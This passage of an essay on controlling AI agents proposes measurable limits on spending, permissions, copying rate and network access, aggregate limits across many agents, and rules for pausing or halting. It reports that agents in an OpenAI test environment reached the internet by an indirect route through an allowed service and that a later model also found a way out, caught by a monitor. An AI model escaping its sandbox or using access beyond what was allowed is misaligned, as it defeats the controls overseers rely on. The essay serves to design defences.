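Restarting an agent is also harder than restarting a reactor. Workers can find a stuck latch in a reactor's breaker within days, but the cause of an agent's behaviour may lie in its training. METR has called for independent investigations of such causes and estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company could hardly halt every agent for that long after each serious alarm. After July, OpenAI examined its paused work piece by piece, let some of it resume under tighter controls, and kept other work on hold. This is a reasonable compromise if the controls do not depend on knowing the cause.

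### Limits that need no judgement of intent

These objections apply mainly to devices that have to recognise bad behaviour. A simpler device can count something.

| Limit | Trigger condition | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | An agent's payments would exceed $500 a day | Block the payment |
| Permissions | An agent requests a file outside its task | Refuse the request |
| Rate | An agent copies more than 100 records a minute | Pause the agent |
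| Network | An agent tries to reach an unapproved address | Block the connection and pause the agent |

None of these requires anyone to decide what the agent was trying to do. The capital limit that could have stopped Knight Capital's router worked on the same principle. An engineer can test such a limit in an afternoon by exceeding it on purpose, and an inspector can repeat the test.

Limiting each agent is not enough when there are many. At 100 records a minute, one agent would need a week to copy a million records, but 1,000 agents could do it in ten minutes. The company therefore also needs a limit on the agents' combined rate, set below the sum of their individual limits.

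The July incident also shows that a limit has to cover every route to the same result. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but the agents found an indirect route through a service they were allowed to use. OpenAI has since placed two separate layers of network controls around its riskier work, restricted outgoing connections to approved destinations, and begun using its own models to search for gaps. It is uncertain whether this is enough, since the September model also found a way out, although a monitor detected it that time.

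An agent can also do harm without exceeding any limit. An agent allowed to send 50 e-mails a day can disclose a secret in the first one. Tighter limits reduce the possible damage but interrupt more legitimate work, such as issuing refunds on a busy day. A company can handle such interruptions by letting an authorised employee raise a limit for a set period, provided the agent cannot raise it itself.

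Simple limits are therefore the best candidates for a mandate, because their triggers are measurable and their mistakes are mostly mild. Automatic pauses of single agents are the next best, even with an imperfect monitor, because a false alarm does so little harm. The evidence on monitors is still too thin for a single alarm to trigger a general halt. At the company with 1,000 agents, a sensible rule would be to page a person when five agents trigger alarms within ten minutes, and to halt everything if nobody answers within two minutes.
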